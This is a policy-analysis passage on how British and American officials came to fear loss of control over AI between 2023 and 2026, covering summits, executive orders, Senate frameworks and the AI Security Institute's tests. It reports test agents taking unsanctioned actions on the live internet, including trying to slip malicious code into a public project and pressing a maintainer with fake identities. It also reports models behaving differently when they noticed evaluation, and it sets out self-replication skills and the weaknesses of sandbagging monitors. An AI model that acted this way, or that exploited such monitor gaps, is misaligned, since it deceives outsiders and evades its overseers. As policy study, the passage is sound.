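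Participants in the Bletchley summit agreed in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the most capable systems could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Chile, Kenya and Rwanda signed, as did the United States and China, so we can infer little from a signature about whether hosts worry more than other countries do.

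Britain's own report of the discussions put more weight on loss of control. Scully (2023), in *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, told Parliament that after seeing demonstrations by the Taskforce, attendees had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". He added that they differed over which risks should come first. One of the demonstrations was about how far AI agents could act independently of the people in charge of them. A host's summary of its own event can't establish whether seeing it made any foreign minister more worried.

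### Worry that did not start in Downing Street

The public letters are an obvious rival explanation. The pause letter appeared a week before the white paper, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google at the start of May to speak freely about its dangers. *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), from the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), noted that concern about risks to society as a whole had grown since March. Much of Sunak's alarm could have come from news coverage. If the alarm view is right, officials with private access should have worried before the public did, but in Britain the public warnings came first or at about the same time.

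Every government could read the letters, but only Britain called a summit of this kind, so something particular to Britain must also have mattered.

One possible explanation for the change in policy is that some government advisers were already worried. The clearest example is Hogarth, who published an essay in the Financial Times in April 2023, two months before his appointment, arguing that the world should slow the race to what he called "God-like AI". The government presumably knew his views when it chose him. But his worry can't be cleanly separated from contact with labs, since he had invested in one and knew many of the people involved. Investors and researchers in London were close to the labs well before any official meeting. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, led the work on both the summit and the institute, according to the UK Government's *Henry De Zoete* page, but the page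 lists only his jobs, not when he became concerned.

The government could also have held the summit out of ambition, without being particularly afraid of AI. Sunak and the chief executives agreed in May that Britain was "well placed to lead" the international discussion. In October Sunak said that leadership on safety would attract jobs and investment, and Clifford wrote in PoliticsHome before the summit that it was already drawing talent and money from the world's top AI companies.

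But ministers already wanted to lead the international conversation in March, when they hoped to do it by showcasing their light-touch approach to regulation. Since that ambition did not change during the year, it can't by itself explain why the government switched from promoting innovation to promoting safety. It more likely explains the scale and speed of the response once somebody had argued that the risk was real. Clifford told MPs that when planning began, just putting AI safety on the international agenda would have counted as success.

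### The charge that firms steered the government

Critics said the government was worrying about the wrong things. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaints that Sunak was giving too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harms AI was already causing. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research group at Cambridge, objected that the policies people cared about were not up for discussion. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineering professor quoted in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), doubted the value of reasoning about the distant future, saying that extrapolations are often no better than random guesses.

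Some critics went further and suggested that the companies had steered ministers toward superintelligence because debating it leaves less time for issues such as biased hiring software or copyright. There is some evidence of deference to the industry. On the evening the summit ended, Sunak interviewed Elon Musk, whose company xAI was developing its own models. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* judged that the summit had met its aims, but described Sunak leaving Musk's claims about the end of work unchallenged and seeking his approval for inviting China.

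Officials rejected the idea that they had neglected present harms. Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the supposed split between groups concerned with present harms and those concerned with existential ones had been "massively oversold". Clifford refused to call the risks long-term because he expected much more powerful models within a year. He also described a demonstration of bias for the summit, in which a model gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the Musk interview silly but the summit "a very good idea". He thought political and technology leaders were plainly right to meet about managing the risks.

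These replies answer the complaint about priorities better than the one about influence. In his speech, Sunak gave the developers' warnings as his reason to act, so they clearly shaped his alarm. It is still disputed whether the developers gave those warnings in bad faith, to avoid other kinds of regulation, but the evidence for that charge is thin. The government had chosen light regulation in March, and the industry had praised it, so firms had little need to invent a distraction in May. If TIME's sources are right, it was Sunak who brought up the extreme risks. Officials were also not simply doing what the firms wanted when they asked for the model weights, though they gave in when the firms refused.

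None of this rules out a subtler kind of capture, in which ministers came to share the labs' alarm without questioning it. Sunak's speeches alone don't show whether he was persuaded by good arguments or merely by the people who most impressed him.

### Words, institutions and law

Sunak's language changed the most during 2023. He spoke at the Royal Society and again at Bletchley about losing control of AI, and few other heads of government had said anything similar.

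The government also turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which later tested models before their release. Mian said that it had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government had promised to continue at that level until the end of the decade. That is a sizeable commitment for a risk that the prime minister considered unlikely, though not all of the money was for loss of control. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, attributes the new oversight of frontier AI in several countries to national security fears, above all that criminals or terrorists might use AI to make cyber or biological weapons. In his October speech, Sunak also promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer. Safety researchers could use some of its computing power, but its main purpose was to help British science and business grow.

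Britain took no binding action. Ministers had said in March that they did not intend to legislate at first, and in October Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The Declaration created no formal obligations. In the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten governments and the European Union agreed with leading AI companies to work together on testing, but Clifford told MPs that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

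A government that thinks a danger is unlikely but very serious, and knows little about it, may reasonably pay to learn more before passing laws. This argument for Britain's restraint depends on the government legislating later if the tests find something bad, and in 2023 it did not say what result would be bad enough.

Sunak also sounded surer of the state's abilities than the evidence justified. In his closing remarks at Bletchley, he claimed that the summit had shown "both the political will and the capability to control this technology" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). Six days later, Mian told MPs that the institute was not yet fully operational and that much of the work it had presented had not been peer reviewed. Sunak may have meant only that governments could regulate AI companies, or he may have wanted to reassure the public. If he meant that anyone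 knew how to keep advanced AI under human control, he was overconfident, even though he was also one of the most alarmed leaders in the world.

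## Britain since 2024: a government that tests the models itself

By 2024 British civil servants were testing frontier models themselves, often before release. They worked at the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the 2023 Taskforce and which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. This is probably the closest contact a government can have with the technology without building its own model. If proximity makes governments more afraid of losing control of AI, the effect should be easiest to find in Britain.

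The Labour government that took office in July 2024 spent its first two years talking mostly about growth and misuse in its main AI announcements. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that July, warned that AI could advance beyond human control, citing the institute. By early December he had not introduced the frontier AI law that Labour had promised in 2024.

### Access without a right to it

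Developers let the AI Security Institute test models before deployment under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The tests give ministers information they would not get from a chief executive's briefing. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two years of tests on more than 30 systems. Staff examine whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or misuse biology, how easily users can get round its safeguards, and whether it has skills that would help it evade human control. In some cyber tests, they can switch off the developer's filters to see what the model can do at its most capable.

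The institute's staff still cannot see everything. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that governments could therefore learn late what AI can do. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, they added that developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often cannot check whether developers keep to their own limits.

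Britain can also lose this access. In September 2026 news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. That month the institute cited Anthropic as saying that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express, he told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Google DeepMind's presence in London evidently did not give Britain a secure right to test frontier models.

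The institute hires people who already know the labs. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then its director, described his colleagues as experts with direct experience of the frontiers of AI. The institute's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, so it can afford a large team by the standards of such bodies. But its recruits may have been worried about AI before they joined, and Henry de Zoete, one of the two directors who wrote to Burnham, had already led the work on the Bletchley summit. The institute's alarm therefore probably does not come entirely from its tests.

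### Skills a model would need to escape

The institute's longest-running evidence on loss of control comes from RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet without help. They cover obtaining a model's weights and computing power, copying the model onto that hardware and keeping it running. On 11 of these evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

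That is a large increase, but the tasks are simplified versions of the real ones. The models did best at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and stay running. To escape in practice, a model would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. With a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The AI Security Institute judged that current models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Its staff cautioned that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to replicate unprompted.

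The government's testers also looked for a second warning sign called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Some models can do this when told to. The testers ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests to find out whether any did it unprompted. They found no model reasoning about underperforming on purpose, although in a few cases a model noticed that it was being evaluated and acted differently.

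If the transcripts were a fair sample and the monitor caught every case, this result would make a sandbagging rate above about 1 in 900 unlikely. If it caught only a tenth of cases, the limit would be about 1 in 90. The monitor reads only what a model writes, including its reasoning, and in the institute's experiments this method became less accurate as tasks got harder. Another tool, which looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, worked well on small models but also lost accuracy when a larger model did a more complex task.

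An official who read all this in December 2025 would have learned that models were rapidly gaining some of the skills needed to escape, but that nobody had seen one try to. Moderate worry and moderate calm both seem defensible on that evidence, so it would be unfair to call a minister overconfident merely for not expressing alarm.

The results of early 2026 were more troubling. The institute had estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that by February, newer models had shortened that to less than five months. In May, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that models try to attack. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI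 tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. These results mainly concerned misuse, for example by criminals, but an AI agent acting on its own initiative could use the same skills.

### What happened in 122 test runs

In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during its tests, aimed at real people and organisations. The institute had not been testing for this behaviour. Its *Incident Report* explains that staff were comparing an old cyber range with a new one, and that the actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

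| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs went wrong, but that figure is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. Some later agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The institute had also deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. It is also unclear whether the agents understood that the people they were dealing with were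 real.

This looks like the mild "deviation" that Uuk and colleagues describe. It was not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because no agent broke out of its test environment and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. But nobody was watching the runs as they happened, so the behaviour, which began on 25 July, went unnoticed until general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on the 28th.

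The institute's explanation of its specialists' mistakes is some of the best evidence from Britain for the overconfidence view. The specialists had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. They also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training meant to make them behave as intended) needed that instruction. NASA's engineers had grown used to damaged O-rings in a somewhat similar way, though there is no sign that the institute's staff had seen earlier misbehaviour and excused it.

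The British institute that tests the models became more worried when it learned what they had done. It said this was the first time it had seen autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world". It also published the names of the models, although it depends on Anthropic and OpenAI for access. If those companies had captured the institute, it would probably have disclosed less.

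### A new name and a missing law

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He said it better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, which are all forms of misuse. He also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

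The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, was partly about growth. In it, Kyle said the change would help Britain "to unleash AI and grow the economy". The government also announced a new agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and science. Kyle insisted the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

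Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* took the new name as a sign that Britain was moving towards the American position, since the government had declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration that same week. The article also predicted that the institute would drop its focus on the risks of AI in favour of cybersecurity and crime. But the renaming changed ministers' emphasis more than the testers' research, and the self-replication results ten months later showed that the prediction was wrong.

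Kyle still had loss of control in mind. In a letter to the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain should not ignore this. The point came near the end, after a long passage on misuse, and he credited it to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio led, rather than to his own department's tests.

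Meanwhile, the government had not produced the law promised in Labour's 2024 manifesto, binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out the government's planned legislation, ministers said more cautiously that they would seek to establish suitable requirements. In February 2025 The Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration.

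Parliament kept up the pressure in September 2026, when its Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill. By late October, Taylor (2026) was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose. She wrote that it kept Britain in touch with the United States and China while "treading a delicate path" as demands for regulation grew.

### How Burnham came to sound alarmed

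Within weeks of taking office in July 2026, Burnham abolished the technology ministry and moved AI policy and the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) also reports a new AI taskforce whose aims included growth. The AI minister gained a seat in cabinet, according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. The people who tested models now had more direct access to the prime minister. Burnham made these changes before the institute discovered the unsanctioned actions.

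By October ministers were speaking more bluntly about AI systems that act on their own. Narayan told developers not to release any system whose risks they could not adequately control, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the government would amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks.

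Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised ministers in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* for offering no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Even the duty to report incidents was only under consideration, and might fall on the operators of essential services instead of the AI companies.

Burnham went further on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He read out the institute's conclusion that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which the institute called highly uncertain. He was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that he would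 chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control.

Government testers clearly advised a prime minister who then repeated their fear in public, but it is less clear that the testing caused the fear. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis on 28 November, and the institute's letter is dated the next day. On the day of the committee hearing, Amodei publicly asked for the US government to have the power to halt dangerous AI development, and OpenAI's leaders called for limits on superintelligence, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports. A cyberattack had also forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it.

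Even the letter relied heavily on figures from the labs to show that AI was starting to build AI. Anthropic had reported that its Claude models did most of the work in 26% of its research tasks in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher managed agents that did nearly six working days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. According to Inc. Russia, the letter acknowledged that much of its data came from the developers' own assessments, and that shortages of computing power or training data might slow progress.

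Burnham may therefore have heard much the same evidence twice, once from the head of Anthropic and once from civil servants using Anthropic's numbers, rather than two independent warnings. But the letter was also based on three years of the institute's own research. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter as saying there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The institute had tested those techniques itself and found ways round the safeguards of every system it examined, so on this point Burnham had better grounds for worry than Sunak did in 2023.

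### Why the alarm produced no law

One explanation for the government's inaction, that only the specialists were alarmed, fits 2025 fairly well but not November 2026, by which time the prime minister himself was alarmed. In 2025 the institute was tracking self-replication while ministers talked about criminals and growth. Even then, Kyle knew the argument about loss of control and had put it in writing, but he seems to have given it less weight than misuse.

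Another possibility is that the tests reassured ministers. When the government announced the institute's results in December 2025, it stressed that these were "controlled tests, not real-world use" and that the institute was already helping companies fix weaknesses before release (the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025)). Officials said in an accompanying factsheet that they wanted to "cut through hype and misinformation". This language is soothing but accurate, and the institute had given the same caveats. The evidence of false reassurance would be stronger if a minister had grown calmer after seeing results or had cited them as a reason not to legislate, but Kyle, Narayan and Burnham did neither in these statements.

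The institute may also have reassured ministers indirectly, by giving them an alternative to passing a law. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reports that ministers announced an extra £120 million for the institute before the October budget. Its directors planned to draft voluntary standards for developers. The funding and the standards are useful, but neither requires companies to do anything.

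Growth policy and relations with Washington best explain the missing law. Ministers wanted investment and partnerships from the same companies that the law would bind. Most of those companies are American, and the events of September 2026 suggested that the White House could interrupt British access to their models. That gives the government reason to avoid a confrontation even if it fears losing control of AI. Relations with Washington can't be the whole explanation, though, because Sunak also declined to legislate in 2023, when the Biden administration was more sympathetic to regulation.

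The relationship did not keep Burnham quiet either. He called for international guardrails two months after Donald Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The pressure seems to have affected binding action much more than speech. In the announcement that accompanied Burnham's warning, his office mentioned only one amendment to the cyber bill, a commitment to review whether the new rules should cover government services. Burnham may still introduce something stronger, since a few weeks is too little time to write a law. The delay before he took office is harder to excuse, because Labour had promised binding rules in 2024 and its ministers had the institute's advice throughout.

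## The Biden administration and Congress, 2023 to January 2025

Most frontier labs are American, so US officials could reach them more easily than British officials could. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training and safety tests, which went further than Britain did that year. His order mentioned models that might evade human control, but his administration gave much more attention to weapons, cyberattacks and China. The four senators who wrote the first congressional plan devoted to extreme AI risks left out loss of control.

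### What officials believed before they met the executives

Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI, was already sure when he entered the White House in 2021 that AI would matter for national security. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a podcast interview recorded in late 2025, he says he became convinced between 2018 and 2020, when researchers worked out the scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power. The strongest evidence for him was a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. OpenAI's release of GPT-3 that May persuaded him further.

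Lab researchers therefore influenced him, but through published work that an official in Canberra or Ottawa could also have read. His technical knowledge probably set him apart. He says understanding the technology is still a big advantage in policy debates, and he advises his students to get closer to it.

Buchanan and a few colleagues spent 2021 and 2022 arguing for limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. The controls came in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A host government therefore acted on AI before most people were worried about it, but it feared a rival's use of powerful computers. Officials justified the controls by pointing to nuclear weapons and cryptology, and Buchanan says the policy makes sense whether or not anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI).

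Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he is "deathly afraid" of Americans inventing AI and other countries working out first how to use it for national security, as Germany did with the tank that Britain and France had invented. ChinaTalk is a podcast about China, so its host would naturally ask about that, and the interview is poor evidence of how much Buchanan worries about losing control. He also spoke to the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein in March 2025. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports that he thinks transformative AI will probably arrive before the end of the decade and has been urging policymakers to take this seriously. Someone can believe that and still expect humans to stay in charge. Buchanan has moved closer to the labs since the events he describes, and now advises Anthropic among other companies.

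### The May meeting and the July promises

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other senior officials met Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google, and Biden dropped in. The official summary from the White House (2023) lists risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but does not mention loss of control. The participants discussed how open companies should be about their systems, how to check that the systems are safe, and how to protect them from attackers.

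When Altman and Amodei met Sunak 20 days later, the joint statement did mention existential threats. The executives' views are unlikely to have changed much in three weeks, so the difference more likely reflects what each government wanted to discuss or was willing to publish. The White House described its own meeting as a chance for officials to share their concerns with the companies. Afterwards, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology’s Risks*, Harris said the private sector had an "ethical, moral and legal responsibility" for the safety of its products. Officials talk to the makers of faulty products in the same way, and her remark doesn't suggest that she thought the companies might lose control of AI.

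The White House meeting took place six weeks after the pause letter and just after Hinton left Google. The official summary still did not mention loss of control, though someone may well have raised it at the meeting.

The subject did come up in July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists capabilities to test for, including the ability to control physical systems and to "self-replicate".

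The origin of the second of these can be roughly traced. In March 2023 OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described an outside group's test of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. On 16 May Altman suggested to a Senate subcommittee that regulators test whether a model can replicate itself and escape "into the wild". Self-replication was in the promises two months later and in a presidential order by the end of October. A fear of losing control does seem to have spread from the labs and the people who tested their models to the US government. But this happened largely in public, so private access may have added little.

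### A reporting rule with a clause about control

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit began, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government what large models they were training or planned to train, who held the models' weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and what their safety tests had found.

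These duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department chose a better definition. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, the best-known model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth of the threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. This suggests that officials thought biological misuse was the nearer danger.

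Owners of very large computing clusters, those capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, also had to report them. A cluster of that size could train a model up to the general threshold in 10^26 / 10^20 = 1 million seconds, or just under 12 days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a month is perhaps more realistic. Companies had to disclose planned training as well as finished models, so officials would have had a chance of spotting such a project in advance.

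Belfield notes that before reporting rules existed, governments learned about a new frontier model when its developer announced it or chose to tell them sooner. American officials did not automatically get information about unreleased models because the labs were in their country. That weakens the argument that hosts become alarmed because they see new capabilities first. American officials were already concerned enough to demand the information before they had it.

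The order applied to what its drafters called dual-use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. They gave three examples:

- making it much easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically;
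- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The third is a form of loss of control, or at least a step towards it. Its wording could include a person who uses a model to hide from the authorities, but it more naturally describes a model that deceives the people in charge of it. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, counted all three as national security risks. The definition also covered models even if their developers had added safeguards, and CNAS explained that anyone with the trained model could remove these for a few hundred dollars.

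Loss of control comes up once more in the order, in the reporting rules. Until the government had written its own guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for "self-replication or propagation". The other safety provisions mostly concern misuse. The order's opening principles name biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure as pressing security risks. The order required the Energy Department to build tools for assessing nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats, but not for assessing models that resist control.

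The order was stronger evidence of alarm than anything Britain did in 2023, because companies had to comply. But it only required them to report. If a company's tests had shown a model copying itself, the company would have had to disclose the result, but the reporting rules would not have stopped it from releasing the model.

The order also included a confident statement that Americans were "more than capable of harnessing AI for justice, security, and opportunity for all". Presidents express this kind of confidence about most issues, so it would be unfair to treat the statement as a considered judgement that advanced AI is controllable.

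### Testing arrived late

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within its standards agency after the order. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests mainly covered biology, cyberattacks and software development.

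These agreements gave the administration its closest contact with unreleased models, but they came less than five months before it left office. Officials had already shown concern in 2023, so the agreements can't have caused it, and there was little time for them to increase it. In Britain, too, officials were afraid before testing began.

The administration's last major statement on the subject was a national security memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024. It directed the institute to test at least two frontier models, including for whether they could carry out malicious acts autonomously or automate the development of other dangerous models. But much of it was about getting the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Buchanan, who worked on it, told ChinaTalk that it gave them "top cover", meaning a president's backing for the change. He wanted them to be able to use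 a new commercial model soon after its release, including on classified networks.

A government can reasonably adopt AI quickly while testing it for loss of control, because it might think that today's models are safe enough to use and that later ones may not be. But doing both shows that officials with good access to the labs feared falling behind as well as losing control, and the fear of falling behind created work for many more agencies.

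### What senators heard

Senators heard the warning about loss of control directly several times. At the hearing on 16 May 2023, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of a more familiar danger, the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare.

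Blumenthal held another hearing in July with three witnesses. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes two of them. Amodei told the senators that existential risk stood at the extreme end of a spectrum of problems, and that highly autonomous systems could be misused "or simply make catastrophic mistakes". Yoshua Bengio said loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years". He also said that an AI whose goal involves keeping itself running has, in effect, a goal of survival, and that people may get only a few chances to give a superhuman system the right goals.

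In these extracts, Bengio, who had no post at a frontier lab, described the mechanism more clearly than Amodei, who ran one. Amodei spent much of his testimony on the possibility that AI would soon help people make biological weapons, so senators who listened to him could have come away more worried about terrorists than about losing control of AI. In September, Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing system for the most sophisticated general-purpose models.

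Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, ran a separate effort with Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Between September and December 2023 they held nine AI Insight Forums, mostly closed to the press. More than 60 senators attended the first, whose guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, as well as union and civil rights leaders. Hawley stayed away and complained that monopolists were being invited to advise Congress in private.

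The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about "doomsday scenarios", and its guests included researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, gave the senators a written statement. As MIRI (2024) summarised it, he saw a significant chance that smarter-than-human AI would pose an existential risk if people did not handle it with extreme care. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, told the forum that he could not see how AI could wipe out humanity.

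Guests published their statements, but there is no public transcript, so it is hard to know what any senator thought of this disagreement. The four organisers' roadmap, published in May 2024, suggests that they were still undecided. In the passage that Wasil and Durgin quote, the organisers note that people do not agree on what AGI is, and ask Senate committees to assess how likely it is and how large its risks would be. They were more definite about funding, and backed at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and development.

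The roadmap may be a fair response to the evidence, though it can look like evasion. A senator who hears one expert predict catastrophe and another dismiss it, and can't judge who is right, has little reason to become much more or less afraid. More contact with experts would help only if it gave the senator some way to tell which of them was right.

### Four extreme risks, without loss of control

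On 16 April 2024, a month before the roadmap, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent Schumer's group their own plan. King's office described it as the first in Congress to deal only with extreme risks from future AI models (*King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2024). King had previously co-chaired a commission on cyber defence.

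AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) covers biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. A developer would notify a federal body before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against these threats, and obtain a licence before release. Models that posed little risk might get a licence for open release, while riskier ones might be available only to vetted customers.

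This would have been much tougher than Biden's order, because the government could have kept a model off the market. But the licensing body would have considered only those four threats. A developer could have disclosed that a model tried to copy itself or deceive its testers, and still been entitled to a licence if it had good safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks. The senators took the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order but left out its third example, the evasion of human control. The new body could have raised such a risk only in its required reports to Congress on "unforeseen challenges and new risks".

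Their public statements have the same emphasis. In the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Romney says the aim is to stop foreign adversaries and bad actors from misusing AI, though he also speaks of risks to "our humanity at large", which sounds like a fear of extinction. All four senators mention keeping America ahead, promoting innovation or seizing an opportunity.

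In its response, MIRI welcomed the plan but asked the senators to also cover what it called risks from model autonomy, such as a model launching a cyberattack to gain resources or manipulating its operators in pursuit of its own goals. The senators' licensing test came just before release, but such risks can arise during training or internal use, so MIRI wanted tests throughout development. It also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already included these risks in their safety policies.

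The senators left out loss of control, which they would probably have included if they had simply been repeating what the labs told them. They may have chosen the part of the labs' message that fitted their existing concerns.

They also had practical reasons to focus on misuse. To test for it, evaluators can ask specialists which tasks are most dangerous and check whether a model helps a non-expert do them. Testing for autonomy is harder, according to MIRI, because evaluators have to work out everything a model can do, and they have no good way to tell whether a test has revealed it all. The senators wanted to staff the licensing body partly with experts on biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security from other federal agencies, but no agency had a comparable staff of experts on AI systems that escape control.

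MIRI cited research finding that the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. If that is right, a model that needed 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order would have needed only about 2.8 × 10^25 when he left office less than 15 months later, not much more than GPT-4 used. Unless officials kept lowering the computing threshold, the rules would soon have stopped covering models as capable as those they had worried about in 2023.

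The senators introduced a bill in December 2024 called the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. Congress did not pass it.

### Did closer contact make officials more afraid?

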